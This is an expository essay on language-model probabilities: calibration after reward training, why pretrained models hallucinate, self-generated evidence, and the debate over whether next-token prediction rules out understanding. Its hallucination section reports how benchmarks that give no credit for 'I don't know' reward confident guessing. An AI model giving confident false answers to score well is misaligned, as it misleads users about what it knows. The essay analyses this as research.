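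0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

The penalty is lowest, at 0.24, when q is 0.6, and it is 0.40 when q is 1.

Token probabilities are also hard to use as probabilities of events because several wordings can describe the same event. A model splits probability between "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads", even though they mean the same thing. We can add up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning, but it is unclear how to count "probably heads".

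The same distinctions apply to opinions. Wagner and Abend imagine a model whose answers about the shape of the Earth follow a 2022 survey of American adults, with 80% for "round", 10% for "flat" and 10% for "not sure". This model would give one user in ten the answer "flat". If it described the split instead, every user would get the same information, but even an accurate description would not show how likely the Earth is to be flat.

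Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities written in current models' answers are often poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the predictions turn out true. They regard this as a weakness that better training can fix, whereas they think token probabilities have the wrong target. That is a good argument about what developers should aim for, but it doesn't show which number is more reliable in an existing model.

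### The keys to the cabinet

Wagner and Abend's main example of the confusion comes from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), which compares two ways of finding out what a model has learned about language. The first is to give it "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are". The second is to quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy wrote that a model that performed the second task perfectly "should have identical probability distributions" in both cases.

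Wagner and Abend point out that this is a mistake. Suppose "are" follows the phrase 70% of the time (again, an invented figure), and "were" and other words make up the rest. A perfect model of text gives "are" a probability of 0.7 after the phrase alone. A perfect answerer gives it a probability close to 1 after the question, because "are" is the correct answer. Wagner and Abend conclude that the gap Hu and Levy found between the two methods is not evidence that the models are deficient.

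That conclusion holds for only one of Hu and Levy's experiments, which scored each model by the log probability it gave to the actual last word of a sentence. A model that puts nearly all its probability on its best guess will score badly there whenever the guess is wrong. The other experiments measured whether a model preferred the right option. After "The archer released the", for instance, it should give "arrow" more probability than "interview", and it should prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied". Concentrating on the best answer costs nothing on these tests, yet reading the probabilities directly still usually worked better than asking. The text probabilities evidently reflected distinctions that the answers missed, which supports Hu and Levy's advice not to conclude from a wrong answer that a model has failed to learn something. (They tested six models from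 the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, so the size of the gap may be out of date.)

Wagner and Abend make a similar criticism of research on overconfidence. Suppose one model, asked when Mark Bils was born, answers "March 22, 1958", and another answers "I think he was born on March 22, 1958, but not sure." A 2024 study by Yona and colleagues compared how decisively models worded their answers with how likely they were to generate them, and counted a large gap as a failure to convey uncertainty faithfully. Wagner and Abend reply that if 22 March is the best candidate, both models should give that date every time, however doubtful it is. In their view, a model that generates an answer with a probability of 0.99 when the answer has a 60% chance of being true is no more at fault than someone who always guesses heads. They call the usual interpretation a "category error" because the two numbers aren't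 supposed to match.

This defence applies only to token probabilities. If an assistant writes that it is 95% sure, and answers it gives with that confidence are right 60% of the time, it is overconfident in the ordinary sense. The defence also assumes that the model concentrates probability on the best available guess, and we can check whether it does.

### The optimum of reward training

The conditional-probability account still fits the part of post-training that uses example answers. Only the source distribution changes, because the model now estimates how the people or programs that supplied the examples would respond.

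Reward training is harder to fit. A reward function gives each response y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). If nothing else mattered, the best model would always give the response with the highest score. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. With p0 for the pretrained model's distribution, q for the new one, and β for the strength of the penalty, a standard version maximises

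average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p0)

The best possible q is

q(y | x) = p0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, call this distribution q\* and rearrange the formula to get r = β × (ln q\* − ln p0 + ln Z). Putting this into the quantity to be maximised leaves β ln Z minus β times the divergence of q from q\*. The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals q\*. The training loss in pretraining splits up in much the same way, with the relative frequencies in the place of q\*.

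Suppose the pretrained model gives "heads" 0.6 and "tails" 0.4, and that the reward is 1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails". With β at 0.5, exp(1 ÷ 0.5) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so

q(heads) = (0.6 × 7.39) ÷ (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.92

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of "heads" after reward training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 |

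The trained model's probability of "heads" also depends on the reward developers choose. If they tossed the coin each time and gave a reward of 1 for a correct guess, "heads" would earn 0.6 on average and "tails" 0.4. With β still at 0.5, the probability of "heads" would rise only to 0.69.

The 0.92 does not seem to estimate anything. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, the pretrained model's estimate for text was also 0.6, and the best guessing strategy is to answer "heads" every time. We can construct a conditional probability of 0.92 by imagining that a pretrained model writes many answers and an editor keeps every "heads" but only 13.5%, or exp(−2), of the "tails". Of the remaining answers, 92% are "heads", so the optimum of reward training is the distribution of text given that it passed this editor. But the developers set the editor's strictness when they chose β, and nobody collected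 a sample of edited text. A model that gave 0.90 instead would miss the optimum of its training, but it would not misestimate any fact about writers or coins.

After reward training, the conditional-probability account holds only in a weak form. The model still returns a distribution over next tokens after any context, and the chain rule still gives the probabilities of its answers. But there is no longer a source distribution, independent of the training, that we could use to check whether those probabilities are wrong. They are even harder to interpret because real training stops short of the optimum and the reward often comes from another network fitted to people's judgements.

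The information in the pretrained probabilities may survive, however. The pretrained odds on heads were 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and the reward multiplied them by 7.39, to about 11 to 1. Anyone who knew the multiplier could divide by it to recover the original odds, and so the 0.6. In a real assistant, the multiplier is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt.

### Calibration before and after post-training

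To test calibration, researchers group a model's answers by the probability the model gave them. If the model is well calibrated, roughly 70% of the answers with a probability of about 0.7 are right. The best-known comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's charts for multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to choose between A, B, C and D. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the version after reinforcement learning was much less so.

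In the pretrained result, the probabilities of letters worked as probabilities of being right. This is less of a problem for Wagner and Abend than it first appears, because multiple-choice questions are a special case. Texts that answer such questions probably give the correct answer in most cases, so predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the truth. There is also only one way to write "B", so probability isn't split between different wordings of the same answer.

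Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce a limited kind of calibration. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to the responses it rates above some threshold. Scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the training loss, so training should already have done this if the network can represent the change. This kind of calibration only requires agreement with the training distribution at a single threshold, and even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have it. Reward training doesn't minimise the pretraining loss, so it has no similar safeguard for calibration.

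Later evidence on assistants is mixed. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues reported good calibration for GPT models in 2024, while Phan and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025. Those studies measured calibration by whether answers were correct. Lovering and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether a model's probabilities matched numbers given in the prompt.

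In one of the study's prompts, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to name the colour he takes. The appropriate probability for "red" is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Other prompts concerned trees struck by lightning and numbers drawn evenly from a range. The study tested twelve assistants, along with the pretrained versions of eight of them. Post-training made the models more likely to answer with one of the relevant words. Google's Gemma 2 9B put 39% of its probability on the two colours before post-training and 99% after it. But post-training also concentrated the probability on one option. On the marble prompts, it reduced the entropy of the models' distributions by half a bit on average, to less than half the entropy implied by the marble counts.

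An accurate guesser would choose red when there is one more red marble, so Wagner and Abend's argument explains part of this result, but not all of it. Lovering and colleagues had instructed the assistants to match their probabilities to the numbers, so a good response would have been "red" about half the time. Many of the errors were also poor guesses. When a prompt mentioned purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 combinations of numbers, including those with more white marbles. A rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the assistants did.

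The frequency of the numbers in ordinary text mattered too. Lovering and colleagues used the longest-match program to count them in a public corpus of three trillion tokens. They found that pretrained models did worse on the marble prompts and word problems when one number was much more common than the other. After post-training, this relationship was generally weaker, and for several assistants it reversed. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on these tasks. The result still shows that a model can concentrate its probabilities without guessing sensibly.

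### Using token probabilities as confidence

Despite these problems, token probabilities may contain useful information about events. The best recent evidence is *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), a single-author preprint. Dixon had a model classify 200 short market commentaries as favourable to risk-taking, unfavourable, mixed or unclear. He compared the probabilities the model gave to phrases expressing each category with the percentages it printed when asked for its confidence. The category with the most phrase probability matched a manually checked label in 88.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% for the printed percentages. The phrase probabilities also did better on measures that penalise misplaced confidence.

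That experiment tested reading more than forecasting, because its labels described what a commentary conveyed rather than what the market did next. In a second experiment, Dixon constructed cases with three possible states and a known correct probability for each. The raw phrase probabilities were a poor guide to uncertainty, since their entropy had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct probabilities. He then fitted a conversion from phrase probabilities to state probabilities on 240 cases and applied it to 100 new ones. The correlation rose to 0.74, and the converted probabilities were close to the correct ones on average.

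We would expect this result if post-training had distorted the probabilities without destroying the information in them. It is also compatible with Wagner and Abend's position, which makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator, since Dixon's conversion is a simple example of one. His results do challenge the practical advice to ask for a percentage and ignore the token probabilities, though Wagner and Abend can cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found stated probabilities better calibrated than token probabilities. Which kind is better calibrated probably depends on the model, the task, and whether anybody has corrected the numbers against known cases.

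Such corrections can also become less reliable when the prompt changes. When Dixon reworded prompts without changing the information in them, the converted probabilities stayed within a preset margin 94% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. When he moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the three states, which also left the correct probabilities unchanged, these figures fell to 71% and 81%.

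### Why a good model of text makes false statements

Adam Kalai and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, since it wrote the dates as digits), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. People call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce them even if every sentence in the training text were true.

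Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. Writers who begin a sentence with "Her birthday is" nearly always finish it with a date, because they know it, so a good model of text will also finish with a date. With no information about which date is right, the model should spread its probability evenly over the 365 days. Each date then has a probability of about 0.27% and is right about 0.27% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though the sentence it writes is false 364 times in 365.

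The general argument compares generating statements with judging them. Take a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the source distribution and half are errors chosen at random. We can use the language model as a judge by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of false output ≥ 2 × share misjudged − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

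Here δ is the calibration gap at that threshold, which pretraining tends to make small. The ratio of valid statements to errors is also small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it will misjudge nearly half the test set, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be false.

For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate also depends on how many of them occur only once in the training text. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, we should expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived a bound of this kind, and the later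 paper extends it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

A model may make errors because it is badly suited to the task, as well as because it lacks facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

Wagner and Abend object that Kalai and Vempala assume a model should be calibrated when it generates answers, whereas a good answerer should not choose answers in proportion to their probabilities. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that estimate text well. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make a false statement, but it would be a very poor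 model of text. Both positions imply that a truthful assistant must deliberately depart from the distribution of text.

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to bring about this departure because developers reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the model should say "I don't know" instead. To do well under this scheme, a model would need some usable estimate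 of its chance of being right, but it would not have to print the number.

### When a model's own output becomes evidence

A model's output joins the context for its next prediction, so its own samples can be counted as evidence about the world. For the coin of unknown bias that landed heads, heads, tails, Bayesian updating gave a probability of 3/5 for another head. If a model samples "heads" from this distribution and adds it to the list, its next prediction for heads rises to 4/6, although nobody has tossed the coin. After thousands of sampled tosses, nearly all the probability will be close to one value of the bias, and a second run from the same three tosses would probably lead to a different value. The martingale test of Falck and colleagues would not detect this, because the predictions still average 3/5 across all possible runs.

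*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls such errors delusions, in which a system "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". They arise when a hidden factor influenced both the actions and the observations in the training data. In real records of coin tosses, the coin's bias affected every entry, so each entry is evidence about the bias and therefore about later tosses. An entry that the model sampled itself did not come from the coin, so it gives no further evidence about the bias.

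The remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, a term from the study of causation for something imposed from outside. If we write "heads" on the list ourselves, we learn nothing about the coin, so the prediction should stay at 3/5 until somebody tosses it again. Ordinary next-token prediction does not distinguish the model's own output from other text, because the network conditions on every token in the context in the same way. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable teaching signals can train a sequence model to make the distinction. They also point out that delusions arise only where there is a hidden factor, and that many practical tasks may be largely unaffected.

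Questions about facts are vulnerable because the hidden factor is often what the writer knew. Suppose an assistant guesses a date and writes that Adam Kalai was born on 15 June, and the user then asks for his star sign. "Gemini" is a good prediction of how such a text continues, since people who state a birthday usually know it and 15 June falls under Gemini. But this assistant guessed the date, so the star sign is a guess too, and repeating the date later in the conversation adds no evidence that it is correct.

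## Does "it only predicts the next token" rule out understanding?

People who deny that language models understand anything often argue that the models only predict the next token. Specialists disagree about the conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The disagreement is partly about what "understand" means, so whether next-token prediction rules out understanding may depend on which kind of understanding we mean.

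### Four things "understanding" can mean

Suppose a friend tells you that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and you understand her. We could mean at least four things by this:

- You are reliably competent with the information. You answer questions about it correctly, however somebody words them.
- You grasp how it connects with other things. You can work out that Rwanda is north of Burundi, and that a flight from Burundi to Rwanda heads roughly north.
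- You know what the words refer to. "Burundi" is the name of a particular country, and you know which one.
- You consciously comprehend the sentence. It makes sense to you as you hear it, which the same sentence in an unfamiliar language would not.

These can occur separately. A pocket calculator adds reliably, but nobody thinks the sums make sense to it. A child who has once heard a physicist mention quarks can refer to them by asking what they are, while knowing almost nothing about how they relate to anything else.

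Beckmann and Queloz further divide the grasp of connections into three kinds, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) as having concepts, keeping track of particular facts, and finding the principles behind the facts. A person may have the concept of Burundi, know that it is south of Rwanda, and know that whenever one place is south of another, the second is north of the first. The reversal curse looks like a failure to apply such a principle.

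### The deflationary argument

Spelled out, the short reason becomes an argument with three premises:

1. A language model only estimates the probability of the next token.
2. Anything that only does this relies on surface statistics, meaning regularities in which words go with which, whatever the words are about.
3. Relying on surface statistics is not understanding.

If all three are true, language models do not understand.

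The phrase most associated with this argument is "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a passage from that paper, which says that a language model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or "any model of the reader's state of mind". Bender and colleagues' reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so. They argue that if the text seems to make sense, it is because human readers can't help supplying the sense themselves.

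Bender and colleagues' argument differs from the three-step argument because they object to what the training lacked and do not claim that predicting tokens is incompatible with meaning. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, also separate the two claims. They point out that real parrots mimic sounds and do not predict words, and that a mechanism that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to meaning. However, Bender and colleagues infer from the training that there is no model of the world behind the text. That is a claim about what is inside the network, so it needs support from something like the second premise.

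The other standard source is Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, considers the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". He says that we are really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, and that "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. "The Shire" is a good answer for "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", and "little star" for "Twinkle twinkle". The first answer is fact, the second fiction and the third part of a rhyme, but the model does the same thing in each case.

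Shanahan concludes that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with "Twinkle, twinkle". We know that "little" comes next, but it makes no sense to say we know *that* twinkle twinkle little. He accepts that a model encodes knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

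Shanahan also considers the reply that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He answers that such mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, because the model has nothing outside its text to check its words against. So he doesn't need the second premise either. His argument would apply even to a network with an elaborate internal model of the world, as long as the network couldn't check whether that model was right.

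Two years later, Shanahan clarified his position in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He writes that readers had taken him to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs, which is not his view. He was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word originally applied to situations like one in which a person goes to look whether a pot is full of water and then changes what she says. A bare language model is far from that situation, a chatbot is a little closer, and the word becomes steadily more appropriate as developers add images, web access, code and robot bodies.

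The best-known critics each hold a more careful position than the three-step argument. The three-step argument is still worth testing because it is the version people use in conversation, and because it is the only one of the three that bases its conclusion on next-token probabilities.

### Every source of text has next-token probabilities

Imagine a writer who composes whole sentences in her head before writing them down. On a given morning she will write "The cat sat" with probability 0.5, "The cat slept" with probability 0.3 and "The dog slept" with probability 0.2. By the chain rule, she also has next-word probabilities:

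| Context | Next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 0.8 |
| The | dog | 0.2 |
| The cat | sat | 0.625 |
| The cat | slept | 0.375 |
| The dog | slept | 1 |

A program that samples from this table one word at a time will write "The cat slept" with probability 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, just as the writer does. Its probabilities for the other two sentences also match hers, even though she was thinking about pets and the program was looking up numbers.

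The result also holds for complex sentences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state that for every distribution over sequences, there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly. If a physicist has definite probabilities for the texts she might write, then she also has next-token probabilities. The same is true of a chess engine that prints its moves or a monkey at a typewriter. Aboulalaâ defines a large language model as a language together with a probability measure on its sequences of words. That definition also covers the output of people who understand every word, so it cannot distinguish them from machines that don't.

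A critic may reply that the physicist has next-token probabilities only as a by-product of thinking about physics, whereas a language model has nothing else. That may be true, but the argument then depends entirely on the word "only". We can't show that the model has nothing else by pointing out that it outputs next-token probabilities, because the physicist does too.

Some critics object instead to writing one token at a time, because small chances of error accumulate over a long text. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but think it misses what most people are worried about. The objection concerns how a model carries out a plan. The model might still have learned a good plan, which a program could rescue by checking for errors and going back.

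Scoring a model one token at a time also puts some pressure on longer passages. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers a detector that can tell stretches of several tokens by the model from real ones, and proves that if such a detector exists, it is possible to lower the model's next-token loss. Suppose that characters who have died keep reappearing in a model's stories more often than in real ones. A version of the model that gave less probability to the tokens that bring them back would predict real stories better. (If the error is rare, the improvement will be small, so training might never get around to it.)

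The first premise is also doubtful for assistants. After reward training, their probabilities no longer estimate any source distribution. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber put the point in terms of function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and now it is a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has apparently not changed the base product to suit them, so on this view it remains a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers change them to make them better at answering questions and giving advice, so answering questions has become part of what they are for.

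That seems right about what assistants are for, but it does little to answer the deflationary argument, because a machine can serve its purpose without understanding. A vending machine, for example, sells drinks without understanding money. Shanahan had also already written in 2022 that his point about what models really do applies to models with post-training too.

### The same probabilities without understanding

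Next-token probabilities can't show that a system lacks understanding, and even very good ones may not show that it has any. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. It could talk sensibly about anything for an hour just by searching the list. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

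In principle, one could run any language model on every possible context up to a certain length and record its next-token probabilities in a table. The table would compute the same function as the model, so it would have the same loss on every text and the same score on every examination. If the model understands what it reads, the table is an example of a system that produces the same outputs without understanding.

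Nobody could build such a table, since even contexts of 20 tokens would need about 10^94 rows. This weakens the example to some extent, as some people think. A network of ordinary size that predicts new text well can't be looking up whole contexts, so it must use more compact methods. But these could be a large collection of narrow rules of thumb rather than anything we would call understanding.

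Not everybody accepts Block's conclusion. Goldstein and Levinstein describe interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, so what goes on inside is not directly relevant. An interpretationist might have to say that the impossible table has beliefs, or find a reason why its behaviour doesn't count. If understanding means reliable competence, the table also matches the model by definition. Block's example matters to people who think, as most do, that grasping how things connect requires some process of connecting them.

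### What a system computes and how it does it

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level specifies how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level specifies the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It may add decimal or binary digits, carrying where needed, and its parts may be toothed wheels or transistors.

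"It predicts the next token" describes what a model computes (the computational level), whereas "it relies on surface statistics" describes how the model computes it (the algorithmic level). The second premise therefore claims that a certain function can be computed in only one way. The writer with her three sentences and Block's list are counterexamples, because they compute their functions in quite different ways, and neither way can be identified from the probabilities.

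Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think that calling language models "just next-token predictors" has the same fault as calling them "just number crunchers". They ask why anyone who insists on what a model *really* does should stop at predicting tokens, when the model does this through a great deal of arithmetic. Hardly anyone says that language models are just number crunchers, presumably because this is true of every program and explains nothing about any of them. Suppose developers train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice about baking. Both predict tokens, so this fact cannot explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but cannot help with whisking an egg.

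In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that we could in principle write out a language model as a single mathematical formula, but the formula would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. To find out what a network can do and how, they argue, we have to change parts of it and see what happens to the output, as neuroscientists do with brains.

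Describing a system at one level doesn't normally rule out descriptions at other levels. We can explain why somebody reached for an umbrella by the firing of her neurons or by her belief that it was raining, and few people think the first explanation refutes the second. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses "it's just predicting the next token" against language models either to accept the same argument against human minds or to explain why one level of explanation rules out the other in machines but not in people.

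They add that next-token prediction is a very general description. It includes arithmetic, such as completing "2 + 2 =", and logic, such as completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model might learn to complete these by reasoning or by remembering similar sentences, and we can't tell which from the training objective.

### The objective and the mechanism

A model's training objective is what training rewards, and its mechanism is how it achieves that. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares the objective to natural selection. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either, and a monk can even choose celibacy. Similarly, rewarding next-token prediction can produce a system whose internal steps are about something else.

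Alexander also draws a closer comparison, between language models and people. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting what its senses will register next and correcting itself when it is wrong. A child might learn addition partly by predicting what her teacher will say after "three plus three is". He argues that people are predictors on the same levels where language models are next-token predictors, and that both are doing something else on the other levels.

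The comparison with evolution shows that the objective doesn't determine the mechanism. Alexander goes further and writes that what prediction produces, in both people and AI systems, looks like "good, normal thinking". But an objective can also produce mechanisms that don't resemble thinking, as natural selection produced plants as well as people. Predictive coding is also a theory about brains that not all neuroscientists accept. We would have to look inside the models to see whether he is right about them.

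Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies to the "stochastic parrots" argument. First, the argument would also count against human understanding, because much human learning is statistical. Second, representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. Some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training may select for it. Third, they point to abilities that nobody trained for directly, such as learning a task from a few examples in a prompt. Fourth, they appeal to what researchers have found inside trained networks.

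These replies are not equally strong. The list of abilities describes only behaviour, and the deflationary argument is consistent with impressive behaviour. The reply about efficient means is more useful, but it shows only that a representation of the world could arise. The fourth reply could show that one has arisen, but that depends entirely on the quality of the findings, which Goldstein and Levinstein admit are mixed.

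*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, gives a stronger version of the second reply. In its example, a physics student online asks a professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. To predict the answer, a system would have to predict the thoughts behind it. The page concludes that an AI which could predict a physicist's novel answer the first time it appeared would "necessarily" be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist.

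Predicting a physics professor's answer to a new question doesn't logically require understanding physics, because an impossibly large lookup table could predict it too. The requirement is much more plausible for systems that could actually exist, since they couldn't store such a table and the answer isn't in their training text. But this argument is about an ideal predictor, and real models predict the professor imperfectly. They might do so by picking up his vocabulary and manner while missing the physics.

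Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the deflationary view with the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which treats genes as the only units that natural selection acts on. They grant that genes matter for inheritance, but object that this view leaves out how genes depend on one another within a genome, and that building an organism takes much more than genes. Likewise, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but it could not assemble a sensible one without having learned a network of relations between tokens. Someone who thinks models learn only surface statistics could accept all of this and reply that they meant exactly such a network. That reply does not contradict Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, who explicitly leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning.

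### When the objective teaches a shortcut

A defender of the deflationary argument can make the weaker claim that prediction *tends* to rely on surface statistics, rather than that it *must*. Training objectives do influence what a system learns, and McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted some of the models' errors from the task they were trained on. If simple regularities are enough to lower the loss, we should expect a network to learn those first.

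Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which this happens. The model gets a scrambled list of connections between points. The connections form several separate paths from a central starting point, like the arms of a star. The model also gets the name of the point at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to that point. An easy method is to trace the single path back from the end to the centre, then write it down in reverse.

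Normal training prevents the network from learning this. At each position, the network predicts the next point from the correct points before it, so from the second step onwards it can find the last point in the list and copy the one connected to it, without planning. Only the first step requires the network to know which arm leads to the goal, and once it has learned to copy, little training signal remains for learning that step. With five arms of ten points each, a network that guesses the first step and copies the rest has a loss of about 1.61 on one token and almost nothing on the other nine, for an average of 0.16. This low average makes the network look like an excellent predictor of the text, even though it chooses the wrong arm four times in five.

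Both kinds of network that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested failed in this way, even on new examples of the same kind they had trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan name the shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but stopped tapping when it noticed involuntary signals from its trainer. When they changed the training so that the network had to predict several tokens without seeing the correct earlier ones, it could solve the task in some settings.

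The experiment supports the second premise only to a limited extent, because Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task to expose the problem, and other text may reward shortcuts less. They found the failure by training and testing networks, and the same kind of network did better when they changed the training. Finding out whether a given model relies on a shortcut therefore requires a similar test.

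### Simplicity and the burden of proof

Another defence appeals to simplicity. If a model's training on text explains everything it does, we don't need to assume that it also understands. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "It learned to predict text" fits whatever a model does, so it doesn't predict anything in particular, whereas more specific hypotheses do. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while she was out of the room. If the model can keep track of people's beliefs, it will also answer differently worded versions correctly, but if it matches superficial patterns, it often won't.

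It is also unclear which explanation is simpler. Block's machine follows a very simple rule but needs an enormous list, while a system that worked out its answers would need more complicated rules but far less storage. For a network of limited size, the simpler hypothesis may be that it works out its answers.

It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who attribute understanding to language models, because people have been too quick to see minds in machines before, as they did with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues start from the opposite default. If a pen pal we had never met wrote coherent and knowledgeable letters for years, we would assume she had a mind, and they think we should treat a machine the same way until we find a reason not to.

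The comparison with the pen pal provides less evidence of understanding than it seems to. Developers train language models on human writing, so we would expect the models' letters to resemble ours whether or not the models understood them. But doubting this evidence only leaves us not knowing whether they understand. Anyone who uses the deflationary argument to claim that they don't has to defend its premises.

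### What the description settles in each sense

We can test directly whether a model is reliably competent, so the description "it only predicts the next token" settles very little about that question. Millière and Buckner discuss a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard questions about false beliefs, and a second study in which small changes to the questions made its performance much worse. Such failures are evidence against competence, but they need interpreting. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may be at a disadvantage because it receives tokens rather than letters. People have lapses too, and many will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

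More persistent failures are harder to excuse. van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would. The third premise is most plausible in cases like this. Still, it was the failures that revealed the problem, and a model that passed every such test would be reliably competent even if it used only statistics.

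Whether a model understands how things connect depends on how it makes its predictions, so the fact that it predicts the next token doesn't settle the question. Calling its method "surface statistics" doesn't help much without specifying what counts as the surface. Word-pair counts are clearly surface statistics. If a network worked out the positions of the pieces from a list of chess moves and used them to predict the next move, it would still be using a statistical regularity, but one that concerns the game and not just the words.

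The important question for whether a model's words refer to anything is whether it learned from text alone, which is separate from whether it predicts tokens. Developers can train a network on images as well as words, or connect it to a robot arm, and still have it predict the next token. If reference requires contact with the world, as Bender and Koller argue with their story of an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable, then two next-token predictors could differ in whether their words refer to anything.

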